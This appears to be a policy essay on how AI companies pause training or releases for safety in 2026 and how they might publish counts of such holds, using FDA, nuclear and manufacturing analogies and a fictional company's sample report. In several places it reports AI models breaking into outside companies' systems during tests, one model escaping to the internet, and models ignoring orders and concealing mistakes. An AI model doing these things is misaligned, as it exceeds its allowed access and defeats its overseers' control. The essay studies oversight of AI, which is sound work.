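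Anthropic paused some of its training as a result of its own investigation. In July its staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks. It could keep training on the safer environments, so this hold was much narrower than OpenAI's in September.

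There is less information about holds at Meta and Google. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In August, Meta disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, but it isn't clear that this caused the delay.

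Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September with restricted initial access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). A company may restrict a launch because the model is dangerous, because the company is short of chips, or because it wants a few large customers to find the bugs first. This launch would be a safety hold only if Google had to meet a safety condition before widening access. The table lists it as a doubtful case, and a strict count should leave it out.

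The total depends on these choices. Counting OpenAI's three August holds as one decision, and the three in Amodei's essay as another, reduces it from fifteen to eleven. Also excluding the government's order and Google's launch reduces it to nine.

### What the fifteen holds have in common

The most striking gap is in the column on who decided, where none of the fourteen holds that companies made themselves has a named person or committee. Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg each spoke publicly about holds, but that doesn't show that they made the decisions. In his testimony, Kolter identified the committee behind two requests but not the models.

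Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI's company and its nonprofit, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. If OpenAI works this way in practice, the company's executives probably made most of the decisions in the table, and the SSC, a committee of the nonprofit, made few. This is weak evidence, however, because Taylor was answering a question about research staff.

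Written rules also played a small part. Only three of the company holds, OpenAI's in August, relate to a threshold in a published safety framework, and even those went beyond what the framework clearly required. Anthropic's pretraining delay was based on a standard it had only just adopted. For the other ten, no written rule is publicly known to have required the hold. Companies can follow a rule without mentioning it, but if the frameworks were the main reason for these decisions, companies would probably cite them more often, since a hold that follows from a published rule makes the rule look good.

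Eight of the fifteen holds stopped training, internal use or both. The other seven stopped or limited a release. Counting only launch reviews could therefore miss about half of the known cases, including OpenAI's whole response to the Hugging Face attack.

Five holds clearly followed an incident or a failure in use: the suspension of OpenAI's model for long tasks, its two August holds on reinforcement learning, its September pause, and Anthropic's pause in training environments. All five stopped training or internal use, probably because the worst incidents of 2026 happened in the companies' own tests and training runs. Where the reasons for a release hold are known, they mostly came from tests or from doubts about safeguards.

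Companies disclosed twelve of the fifteen holds themselves, through posts, reports or public remarks by their chief executives. One hold came out in the press, one in a stock market filing, and one when users lost access. None of the fifteen came out in court, but Kolter testified about two formal requests, at least one of which was not previously public, and an unknown number of informal delays. He testified for one morning about a single committee, and may have revealed more delays than OpenAI had announced in the previous year and a half.

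### Whether holds are becoming routine

Four of the fifteen holds became public before August 2026, and the other eleven, at four different companies, became public in the four months that followed. This is the best evidence that holds are becoming a normal part of AI development. The reasons for holds have also broadened. OpenAI stopped because of an escape in September, while Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay to pretraining.

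Some of the increase probably comes from companies disclosing more of their holds. After the Hugging Face attack, journalists, legislators and investors were asking what the companies had done, and companies began announcing pauses that nobody would have mentioned in 2025. The figures can't show how much of the increase comes from more holds and how much from more announcements. There is also no sign yet that holds have become routine, with a known committee applying a written rule and the launch team expecting it.

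Tech Trenches takes the less charitable view that companies announce holds when doing so helps them. Anthropic described its pretraining delay to investors as a business risk that could cost revenue. A month later, after its shares began trading, Amodei presented what was probably the same delay as an example of responsible development, alongside proposals for legislation. Zuckerberg mentioned the Muse delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and OpenAI cited its September pause to support common standards.

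Anthropic's share price doesn't establish how much the delay cost the company, or whether it helped the business. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but the delay had been public for five weeks, so the price should already have reflected it. Tech Trenches adds that a major share index was including the company from that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

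The record also suggests that companies don't publish only flattering holds. OpenAI couldn't explain its September pause without admitting that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's filing disclosed both the pretraining delay and that four of its models had got into outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI apparently said nothing publicly about the SSC's two formal requests until Kolter testified, though they would have been a good answer to critics who doubted that the committee did anything. thezvi seems closer to the truth in describing Anthropic as a company that sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to.

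A better explanation for most of the disclosures is that the company already had something to explain. Altman had promised a date for the open-weight model, so he needed to give a reason for missing it. The August and September holds were disclosed with accounts of incidents or dangerous abilities. Anthropic had to tell investors about risks to its business, and Amodei wanted examples for a political argument. When nobody outside the company knows the launch date and nothing has visibly gone wrong, the company can delay a model without telling anyone. The SSC's undisclosed requests fit this pattern, and so would most of the "many other times" when it asked for more data.

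If this is right, the known holds are a poor guide to companies that have had less to explain, such as Google. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to KTVU. No Google hold on training or internal use is publicly known. The table would look the same whether Google quietly stopped the work and fixed the problem or carried on.

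## Judging what a published number of holds proves

No AI company appears to publish how many launches it reviewed and how many holds it imposed in a given period. Outsiders would learn more from these numbers than from today's scattered disclosures, but they could easily infer too much. A company that reports no holds may have a useless veto, or it may have had no dangerous launches to hold.

### Why a hold is better evidence than a promise

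A company gives up nothing when it promises to stop dangerous launches, so one that doesn't intend to keep the promise can publish the same safety framework as one that does. Outsiders can't tell the two apart by reading the framework. They also can't tell by watching for a year in which no dangerous model comes along, because both companies will launch everything on time.

A hold separates the two companies because it is expensive. Customers wait, costly chips may sit idle, and a rival may release its model first. Economists call such an action a costly signal, because a company that didn't mean its promise would have little reason to take it. A confirmed hold is therefore good evidence that the company kept a promise that had been easy to make.

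The strength of that evidence depends on what the company gave up. A hold on a finished model that customers are waiting for is much more convincing than a hold on one that engineers are still repairing. Someone other than the company also has to confirm the hold, because a company can claim to have stopped a launch as easily as it can promise to stop one.

### A worked example with 20 launch reviews

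As an illustration, suppose a working veto stops 10% of launches and a nominal one stops 1%. An outsider at first considers a company's veto equally likely to be either kind. The company then reports 20 launch reviews and no holds.

A company with a working veto would have no holds in 20 reviews about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and a company with a nominal veto about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The chance that the veto works is therefore 12 ÷ (12 + 82), or about 13%.

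If the company had reported two holds, the chance would have risen to about 95%. Both results come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence:

> odds after = odds before × (w ÷ n)^h × ((1 − w) ÷ (1 − n))^(r − h)

Here r is the number of reviews, h is the number of holds, w is the share of launches that a working veto would stop, and n is the share that a nominal veto would stop. With the shares above, each hold multiplies the odds of a working veto by 10, and each review without a hold multiplies them by about 0.91. Two holds and 18 reviews without a hold turn even odds into odds of 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

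How much a number of holds proves depends heavily on the number of reviews. By the same arithmetic, the two formal delays that Zico Kolter described in court would imply a 98% chance that his committee had a working veto if it had reviewed eight models, but only a 73% chance if it had reviewed 40.

The result fails if the company's launches are seldom risky. A working veto stops 10% of launches only if about 10% give somebody a reason to stop them. If the company mostly releases minor updates, a working veto might stop only 2%. A nominal veto would still stop 1%, because even a company that ignores its own rules will occasionally delay a launch when everyone agrees it should.

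| Holds in 20 reviews | Chance the veto works, if a working one stops 10% of launches | Chance the veto works, if a working one stops 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 45% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 95% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 87% |

In the right-hand column, an outsider who sees no holds learns almost nothing, because their estimate only falls from 50% to 45%. The company would need about 188 reviews without a hold to bring it down to 13%. Nobody knows which column describes a real AI company.

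The formula also treats every review as separate, but holds tend to come in clusters. OpenAI's three holds in August 2026 all followed from the same concerns. If two reported holds had a single cause, it would be safer to count them as one, which lowers the probability from 95% to about 62%. The result also depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who started by giving the veto only a 20% chance of working would reach 82% after two separate holds.

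Statisticians can also calculate which hold rates a record with no holds rules out, without assuming that a veto must be one of two kinds. Zero holds in 20 reviews is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, the usual 95% bound, because at that rate there would still be no holds in 20 reviews about 5% of the time. A company would need 59 reviews without a hold to lower the bound to 5%, which would take about six years at ten reviews a year.

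Published hold counts can't be used to rank companies by safety, because a developer that builds dangerous models carelessly will give its reviewers more reasons to stop a launch and may end up with more holds than a careful rival.

### What drug companies left out of their press releases

The calculation assumes the company reports every hold. If the company chooses which ones to announce, the number proves much less. A study of US drug companies measured how much can go unreported.

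When the FDA decides not to approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter* with its reasons. For years the FDA kept these letters confidential, so the public usually relied on the company's press release. Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, and colleagues compared the two in the British Medical Journal in 2015. They took all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013, divided the letters into 687 separate statements, and looked for each one in the press releases. A statement counted as matched if the release covered the same issue. These were the results, several of which RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes from the study:

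| What the FDA wrote | Total | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements of a problem | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new clinical trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates | 7 | 1 (14%) |

For 11 of the 61 letters, the company issued no press release, and for another 13, the release matched nothing in the letter. So in 24 cases, or 39%, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release. Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) reported that what companies did publish was typically accurate but incomplete.

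In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015), the lawyers Karst and Torrente criticised the study from the industry's side. They objected that Lurie's team hadn't checked which of the 687 reasons were material, meaning important to investors. They also saw the paper as advocacy, because several of its authors worked for an agency that wanted to publish the letters. The materiality objection weakens the 14% figure, since the study gave minor and serious problems the same weight. But it does little to explain why 13 companies didn't mention needing a new clinical trial, which can delay a drug for years, or why six left out higher death rates.

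FDA staff later found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when the agency refuses to review an application at all. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) reports that applicants had disclosed only 16 of 103 refusals and 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons.

AI companies may leave out more or less than 86% of their reasons, and their omissions may be slanted differently. A drug company can't choose what the FDA objects to, whereas an AI company decides both whether to stop a launch and whether to announce it. Lurie's team could measure the omissions only because the FDA had written its own account, and for most AI holds there is no account except the company's.

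In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 of the letters. All of them concerned drugs that it later approved, and most were already public, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025). The FDA took a larger step that September, when it posted 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly.

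Companies seem to have become more open as a result. In February 2026, Disc Medicine published its rejection letter when it announced that the FDA had turned down its drug. Analysts interviewed by the biotech news site BioSpace for *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* thought companies were generally giving more detail, though one of them, Ritu Baral of the investment bank TD Cowen, said she hadn't seen a formal measurement of the effect. The change is still plausible, because a company has little to gain from a partial account if the regulator will soon publish the full one.

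Publication may also change the documents. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, expects companies to write their applications differently and the FDA to write its letters differently, now that both know the public will read them. People who review AI models might likewise write less frankly if they know outsiders will read their reasons for a hold. This is a reason to publish the number of holds and a short explanation while keeping the reviewers' working notes private.

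### Whether counting shutdowns deters operators from making them

People may hesitate to call a hold if it adds to a public total that their managers want to keep low. The US nuclear industry raised this objection to a count of reactor shutdowns, and the regulator ran a trial to try to settle it.

A *scram* is a rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Safety systems trigger some scrams automatically, and operators trigger others by hand when they see trouble. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides each reactor's unplanned scrams over the past year by its hours of operation and multiplies the result by 7,000, roughly the hours a reactor runs in a year. It compares this rate with fixed thresholds. A high rate can mean that a plant has unreliable equipment or makes too many mistakes.

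But a manual scram may be exactly what a careful operator should do. In an earlier dispute, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had warned that emphasis on numbers such as unplanned scrams "could cause unsafe practices" among plant staff, according to an NRC paper on how to answer the warning. The dispute returned in 2000, when the NRC introduced a new oversight system. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) records that some industry representatives argued that counting manual scrams would send managers and operators the wrong message.

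The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead. A shutdown would count if it took the reactor out of operation within 15 minutes, whatever method the operators used. For six months from October 2000, volunteer plants reported both figures and recorded the same eight events under each definition.

NRC (2002) explains why the agency rejected the new measure anyway. Its staff reviewed all 92 scrams the industry reported in 2000 and found 13, about 14%, that the proposed definition would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have captured six of them, but the working group of regulators and industry managers couldn't find one for the other seven. The group also concluded that the new measure did not resolve the worry about hesitant operators. The NRC kept its original indicator, which includes manual scrams and still appears in NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance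 Indicators* (2025).

The trial couldn't have shown whether counting scrams deters operators from starting them, because it compared two ways of counting the same events. A scram that an operator should have started but didn't would be missing from both counts. The objection therefore remains open, and the NRC in effect accepted some risk of deterrence to keep its count complete.

AI companies can reduce that risk more easily. The NRC treats scrams as a sign of trouble at a plant, so a lower number looks better. A company can publish its hold count without setting a threshold or target, keep the number out of bonuses and performance reviews, and report a company-wide total that doesn't identify who called each hold. Some pressure would remain, since executives may still dislike explaining a high number.

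The 13 missing scrams point to a form of evasion that is more likely than intimidation. Managers who want a low hold count can ask reviewers to request more data until the problem is fixed, which turns a formal hold into an informal delay. The company must therefore define a hold before it starts counting and announce any change to the definition. Even then, people will argue about difficult cases. NEI (2026), a paper from the nuclear industry's trade association, complains that a related measure, for scrams with complications, still produces more requests for clarification than any other in the system, more than two decades after the NRC's reforms.

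The nuclear rules also protect against misleading rates based on small numbers. Under the definition that the NRC tested, a reactor that had run for fewer than 2,400 hours in a year got no rate, because a single shutdown could have pushed it over a threshold. The plant still had to report the raw figures. An AI company with few launches should likewise publish its counts without a rate. One hold in four reviews is 25%, but the true rate could be anything from under 1% to about 80%, so "a 25% hold rate" would look far more precise than it is.

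### Two thousand pulls a week at Toyota and two at Ford

A low count can also mean that people are afraid to speak up. In Toyota's car factories, for example, assembly workers can pull an *andon* cord when they notice a defect. The BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it 2,000 times a week, compared with twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. It attributed the gap to "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers.

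Toyota's figure makes it look very unlikely that Ford's trucks had almost no defects, which an outsider might have concluded if Ford had published its figure alone. The comparison is inexact, because the BBC's passage doesn't say how many people worked at each plant, how many vehicles they built or how many defects they missed. Differences in size could hardly explain a thousandfold gap, but Ford's workers may have reported problems in other ways. Mistrust is a reasonable explanation, though the numbers alone don't prove it.

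Ford had difficulty despite its preparation. It had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before opening the plant and had created a team leader role to respond to pulls, according to Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), by the manufacturing consultant Mark Graban. His later post, *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), recounts what the researcher Jeff Liker told him: Ford's managers compared the plant unfavourably with a sister plant that ran without team leaders, and the role disappeared. A worker who pulls a cord and gets no help will probably not pull it again. Graban thinks that people often go quiet because speaking up had no effect before, and not only because they fear punishment.

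The BBC's figure of 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota counts the concerns workers raised, while a hold count is closer to the number of times the line stopped. A pull summons a team leader, and the line keeps moving for a short time. It stops only if the worker and team leader can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. At a Toyota plant that Lean Blog (2012) describes, there was about one team leader for every eight workers, and most pulls ended without a stoppage.

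AI companies could publish the number of written concerns staff raise alongside the number of holds. Suppose two companies each report 20 launch reviews and no holds, but staff at the first raised 40 written concerns and staff at the second raised none. An outsider should worry more about the second company, because staff at the first evidently believed that raising concerns was worthwhile. Nobody could be sure, though, that the first company had handled those concerns well.

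Frequent stops can also be a sign of efficiency. In 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that when too many finished vehicles need repair, the company has to "stop the main plant" to clear the backlog. Graban contrasts this with Toyota, which stops one part of the line for seconds or minutes while the fault is still easy to fix. Similarly, a company with several three-day holds may be running its launches better than one with a single three-month hold.

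### Padding the count with trivial holds

Once a company knows that outsiders admire holds, it has a reason to produce more of them. It could record a hold every time a test crashes, or schedule a launch a week too early and then hold it until the date it intended all along.

Trivial holds make the count weaker evidence of a working veto, even if some of the holds are real. In the worked example, a nominal veto stopped 1% of launches. If the company adds enough trivial holds to raise that rate to 5%, two holds in 20 reviews make a working veto only 60% likely, down from 95%. If it raises the rate to 10%, readers can no longer use the count to tell a working veto from a nominal one.

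A reader can guard against padding by ignoring holds that had no consequences for the company. A hold deserves more weight if it moved a date that customers already knew, or if reviewers imposed it under a trigger the company had written down beforehand. Padding also makes it harder for a company to hide real holds as informal delays. If it records a hold for every crashed test, it will struggle to explain why a failed safety test led only to a request for more data.

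### How investors might read the number

Shareholders may sell if they take a hold as a sign that a model has failed. A company that expects this may avoid placing holds or recording them.

If investors punish a company for holds, each hold is better evidence of sincerity because it cost the company more, but the company will also make fewer of them. Publishing the number regularly should ease this problem but not solve it. Investors may assume the worst about an isolated announcement, but they can compare a yearly figure with those from earlier years.

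Investors' response to the FDA's letters suggests that they can value bad news if they trust it. Baral told BioSpace that the response was "unanimously positive". Analysts no longer had to rely on a company's own account of its rejection. Baral was speaking for people who trade on such information, so the companies may have been less pleased.

Debevoise, a law firm, warned drug companies in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that shareholders and enforcement agencies can now compare a company's statements with the FDA's reasons and cite any discrepancy. An AI company that told investors a launch was on schedule could face the same problem if its hold count later showed otherwise. The risk is serious for a company that has misled people, but it is a weak reason for an honest company not to publish. An honest company might still have to pay for a lawsuit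 over a careless statement, so it has good reason to have its lawyers check the count before publishing it.

### Whether a count would reveal secrets

Drug companies' main objection to publishing the letters concerned trade secrets. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed company. The firm claimed that one published letter had given competitors "a roadmap" to approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. The company wanted the FDA to warn manufacturers before publishing a letter and give them ten days to object, as BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters* reports. It also complained that some letters had revealed unannounced applications.

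The petition had an effect. Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* reports that the FDA stopped releasing new letters that month. It resumed on 10 July with a batch of 14, according to Fierce Biotech. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the FDA appeared to have paused again by 12 November. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed the policy, had left in May. The first pause came about seven months after he promised prompt publication.

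Removing secrets from the letters also takes work. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that Scott Gottlieb, an earlier FDA commissioner, decided against publishing them because redaction would have taken too many staff. He said industry's objections were never the reason.

A hold count avoids most of these difficulties because it is much shorter than a letter. "Two holds in 20 launch reviews" would not help a competitor build a model and contains nothing to redact. The complaint about unannounced applications still applies. If a company normally reviews one model a quarter and then reports four, its rivals may guess that it has something new. Publishing the count once a year would hide most of that information.

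The reasons for a hold are more sensitive than the number of holds, since a full account of a failed biology test could help someone repeat the dangerous part. A company can name the general area of risk and leave out the method. It can also count a hold over a security flaw in that year's total but wait to describe the flaw until it is fixed.

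## Publishing the record of holds and having it checked

Readers can interpret a figure such as "two holds in 20 launch reviews" only if they know what the company counts as a hold and as a review. The company also has to decide how to separate serious holds from trivial ones, what it may leave out, and who can check the result. Regulators and older industries have faced each of these choices.

### What to count, and out of how many

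Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it sends the FDA an application, and the agency has 30 days to object. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a clinical hold as an FDA order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that has begun. An AI company's definition should also cover both delays and suspensions, since about half of the publicly known AI holds stopped training or internal use rather than a release. The FDA's definition also depends on a single document, the order, which prevents later disputes about whether a hold took place.

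FDA researchers used this definition to study every first application to the agency's drug centre in fiscal year 2013. The FDA put 125 of the 1,410 applications (8.9%) on hold within 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, ahead of clinical concerns and animal toxicology. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

The 8.9% figure is easy to interpret because the researchers chose the group, the period and the follow-up in advance. It excludes trials that the FDA stopped after they had started. An AI company that counts only holds at launch reviews would similarly miss holds that began between reviews, so it needs to report those separately.

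Hold counts published without the number of applications can exaggerate how much stricter a regulator has become. The Wall Street Journal found that FDA holds rose by 66% from 2014 to 2021. Trial applications rose by 43% over the same period, so holds per application rose by only about 16%.

Totals also depend on whose holds they include. The Journal counted 747 FDA holds in 2022, while Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* gives 380 for the drug centre in fiscal year 2022. The first figure covers more of the agency, and the two years start on different dates. The counts may also treat partial or repeated holds differently. A company can prevent this confusion by publishing its definition with the total.

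The FDA's count of holds misses problems that are settled informally, and this gap matters more for AI. In the preamble to its hold rule, the FDA discusses a promise to try to settle a problem with the company before ordering a hold. If the talks succeed, there is no order to count. Zico Kolter's testimony suggests that most of the delays caused by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) were informal in the same way, so an AI company should also count informal delays, in a separate column.

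The report also needs a rule for holds with no clear ending. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* found that companies had suspended 298 of 9,542 registered trials, or 3.1%. It classified each suspended trial as ended early, resumed or still on hold, and counted it as still on hold unless someone had expressly ended or resumed it. Under the same rule, an AI company couldn't drop an old hold from the record just because the product was no longer a priority.

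The Chinese figure of 3.1% covers suspensions by the companies running the trials, while the American figure of 8.9% covers orders from a regulator in an application's first 30 days. The lower Chinese figure therefore doesn't show that Chinese trials were safer.

AI companies that already require a review at every stage, as OpenAI does, should find the denominator easy to collect, since they only have to keep a list of those reviews.

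### How serious each hold was

A crashed test and an escaped model can each cause a hold, and the total number of holds counts them equally. The oil industry dealt with a similar problem after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board asked the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, to develop a standard for measuring how well companies prevent such accidents. API published it in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754.

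Keim (2012) described its four tiers in *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*, a set of slides from the American Petroleum Institute. Tier 1 covers the worst leaks and Tier 2 the lesser ones. A leak that causes a fire falls into Tier 1 if the damage exceeds $100,000 and into Tier 2 if it exceeds $2,500. Tier 3 counts "challenges to safety systems" that don't cause a Tier 1 or Tier 2 leak, such as a process that goes past its safe limits or sets off an emergency device. Tier 4 measures routine discipline, including whether staff finish their training and inspections on time.

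Only the first two tiers are meant for the public. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* describes Tiers 3 and 4 as intended for internal use at individual facilities. Keim says this is because plants differ too much to share one set of Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures. Each company therefore chooses its own, and outsiders can't fairly compare the results. Every site must still report all four tiers to its employees each year.

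Most safety holds resemble Tier 3 events, since a safeguard or a reviewer stopped something before it did harm. The oil industry's scheme would not make them public. Keim's reasoning is a good argument against ranking AI companies by their holds, but a weaker one against publishing the number of holds, because readers can still compare a company with its own earlier years. A company could also go several years without a serious accident and then have a terrible one, and a public record of accidents alone would show no serious problem until then.

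How the standard was written is another reason for caution. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the steelworkers' union left the drafting committee in August 2009 to protest its imbalance, and the committee had no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups. If AI companies wrote a similar standard by themselves, they would decide which of their own warnings to keep private.

An AI company could adapt the tiers into four grades:

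- Grade 1: the model harmed someone outside the company or got into an outsider's systems.
- Grade 2: a safeguard failed while the model was in use or in training, but no outsider suffered harm.
- Grade 3: a test, a reviewer or an objector raised a possible danger before the model reached its next stage.
- Grade 4: the company missed a step, such as a required test.

These grades are based on what happened, not how alarming it felt, so two people reading the same file should usually assign the same grade. A Grade 3 hold can still concern a far worse danger than a Grade 2 hold, so the report should also name the trigger.

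In 2012, the American Petroleum Institute planned to publish oil companies' results in stages: industry totals for that year, company results without names for 2013, and named results for 2014. The delay gave companies time to learn the definitions. An AI company has less need to wait, because it can publish its own first-year figures and label them provisional.

### Holds that a company can't describe in public

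Publishing the full details of some holds could help an attacker, because they involve an unfixed security flaw or a sensitive test result. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks, has a harder disclosure problem because the law generally forbids it from revealing what the parties file. It still publishes annual tables showing how many cases it received and their outcomes, broken down by industry and the buyer's country.

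In 2023, companies filed 233 full notices with CFIUS. It opened 128 in-depth investigations, and companies withdrew 57 notices. The president can block a purchase but did not block any that year.

The last figure understates how often CFIUS stops deals, because companies often withdraw a notice when they expect trouble. Many file again after changing the terms, while others give up the deal. The annual report separates the companies that gave up over security concerns from those that gave up for business reasons. An AI company needs a similar entry for launches that a team abandons during review, because the reviewers may have stopped a dangerous model without voting on it.

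CFIUS handles enough cases that it can publish totals without revealing any single case. An AI company with three holds has too few for that, and an entry such as "one hold, cybersecurity, November" may be enough for a journalist to identify the model. The company can leave out the month or merge two categories, but it should still include the hold in the total.

California's SB 53 lets a company redact its safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule is sensible, and a hold report could follow it too, so that an auditor can later judge whether each redaction was necessary.

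### Dissent that reaches the public

A company can report an override accurately and still leave out that its best biologist objected. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a programme that makes it harder to leave out such objections. An employee who disagrees with an agency position can file a *differing professional opinion*. A panel reviews it, and usually one panel member is chosen from names the objector suggested. A senior manager then makes a decision, which the objector can appeal. When the case closes, the NRC publishes a summary, and the objector can ask the agency to release the whole file.

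Michael Peck used the programme in 2013 to argue that Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector there. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in September 2014. The NRC then released the file, with his argument and the agency's answers, but the Associated Press had already reported on a leaked copy.

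Other engineers can use the released file to examine the dispute, though it doesn't prove that either side was right about the faults. The leak also suggests a reason to publish promptly, since the public first heard about the disagreement without the agency's reply.

An AI company's report should give the number of dissents, the issue in each and the outcome. It should include a dissenter's own text only with their consent. On a launch team of 30 people, colleagues could easily recognise who wrote an anonymous objection, and a company that published it without consent would probably receive fewer objections the following year.

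### The fields of the report

A usable annual report needs eight fields:

1. Launch reviews. The number of decisions on whether a model could move to its next stage, broken down by stage and including launches that a team abandoned during review.
2. Formal holds. One row for each, with the stage, the trigger, the grade and the person or body that called it. Holds that began between reviews go in the same list, with a mark to keep them out of the rate.
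3. Informal delays. The number of launches affected and the total days lost.
4. Days held. The time from the decision to stop until work resumed. For a hold still in force, the count runs to the end of the reporting period.
5. How each hold ended. Either the company met the release condition, reviewers found no danger, someone overrode the hold, the company dropped the model, or the hold is still in force.
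6. Overrides. Who went ahead, on what ground, what dissenters wrote and what happened afterwards. Exemptions from review belong here too.
7. Publication lag. The days between the start of a hold and the company's first public mention of it.
8. Redactions. What kind of information is missing, why, and when the company expects to release it.

For long holds, the internal record should also include the date the launch team asked for the hold to end. An auditor can then tell whether the launch was waiting for engineers to fix the model or for reviewers to read the evidence. The FDA must answer similar requests to lift clinical holds within 30 calendar days, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018).

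### A specimen report with 24 launch reviews

Harrow, the fictional company whose chief executive overrode a hold in March, might publish this report for the previous year on 29 January. Its definition of a hold hasn't changed since the last report.

| Stage | Reviews | Passed on schedule | Informal delays | Formal holds | Abandoned during review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
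| Internal use | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Public release | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

One release had both an informal delay and a formal hold, so the outcomes add up to 25. Harrow also placed two holds between reviews, for a total of five formal holds.

| Hold began | Stage | Trigger | Grade | Called by | Days held | How it ended | Days until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
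| 27 February | Public release | Volunteers planned dangerous laboratory work with the model's help | 3 | Safety committee | 12 | Override | 336 |
| 18 May, between reviews | Training | A model reached the internet from a closed test | 2 | On-call engineer | 21 | Release condition met | 23 |
| 6 July | Internal use | A required test was missing | 4 | Safety committee | 4 | Release condition met | 207 |
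| 14 September, between reviews | Internal use | An outside evaluator thought that monitoring records were incomplete | 3 | The evaluator | 3 | Reviewers found the records complete | 137 |
| 2 November | Public release | Testers defeated a safeguard | 3 | Safety committee | 59 | Still in force on 31 December | 88 |

| Other items | Entry |
|---|---|
| Informal delays | 38 days in total, the longest 11 days. Four followed crashed or incomplete tests, and three followed requests for more expert testing |
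| Overrides | One. On 10 March the chief executive ended the February hold, and the model came out the next day, before outside testers had finished a 14-day test. The ground was new evidence of lower danger. The testers finished without getting a biology answer |
| Exemptions from review | None |
| Dissents | Two. The committee chair's objection to the override is attached. The author of the other, about the missing test in July, asked Harrow not to publish it |
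| Written concerns from staff and evaluators | 31, one of which started a hold |
| Redactions | One. Harrow will describe the attack behind the November hold within 30 days of fixing the weakness |

Harrow's chief executive released the model in the middle of a safety test, and the public didn't learn this until 324 days after the release. The override turned out harmless, but that doesn't settle whether it was a good decision. Despite its flaws, the report is useful because readers can see all of this without a leak.

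Harrow rightly gives no percentage, because three holds in 24 reviews is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

### How a weak report would describe the same year

Harrow could have published this paragraph instead:

> We take safety seriously and never hesitate to delay a launch. This year we held three models until our teams were satisfied that they could move forward.

The paragraph doesn't give the number of reviews, so readers can't tell whether three holds is a lot. OpenAI was candid about this problem when it published six reports on unexpected model behavior in September 2026. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes that OpenAI warned readers not to treat the reports as a full list or as evidence of how often such behavior occurs. With that warning, the reports are useful descriptions of single cases. A hold count published without the number of reviews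 would mislead more people because it looks like a statistic.

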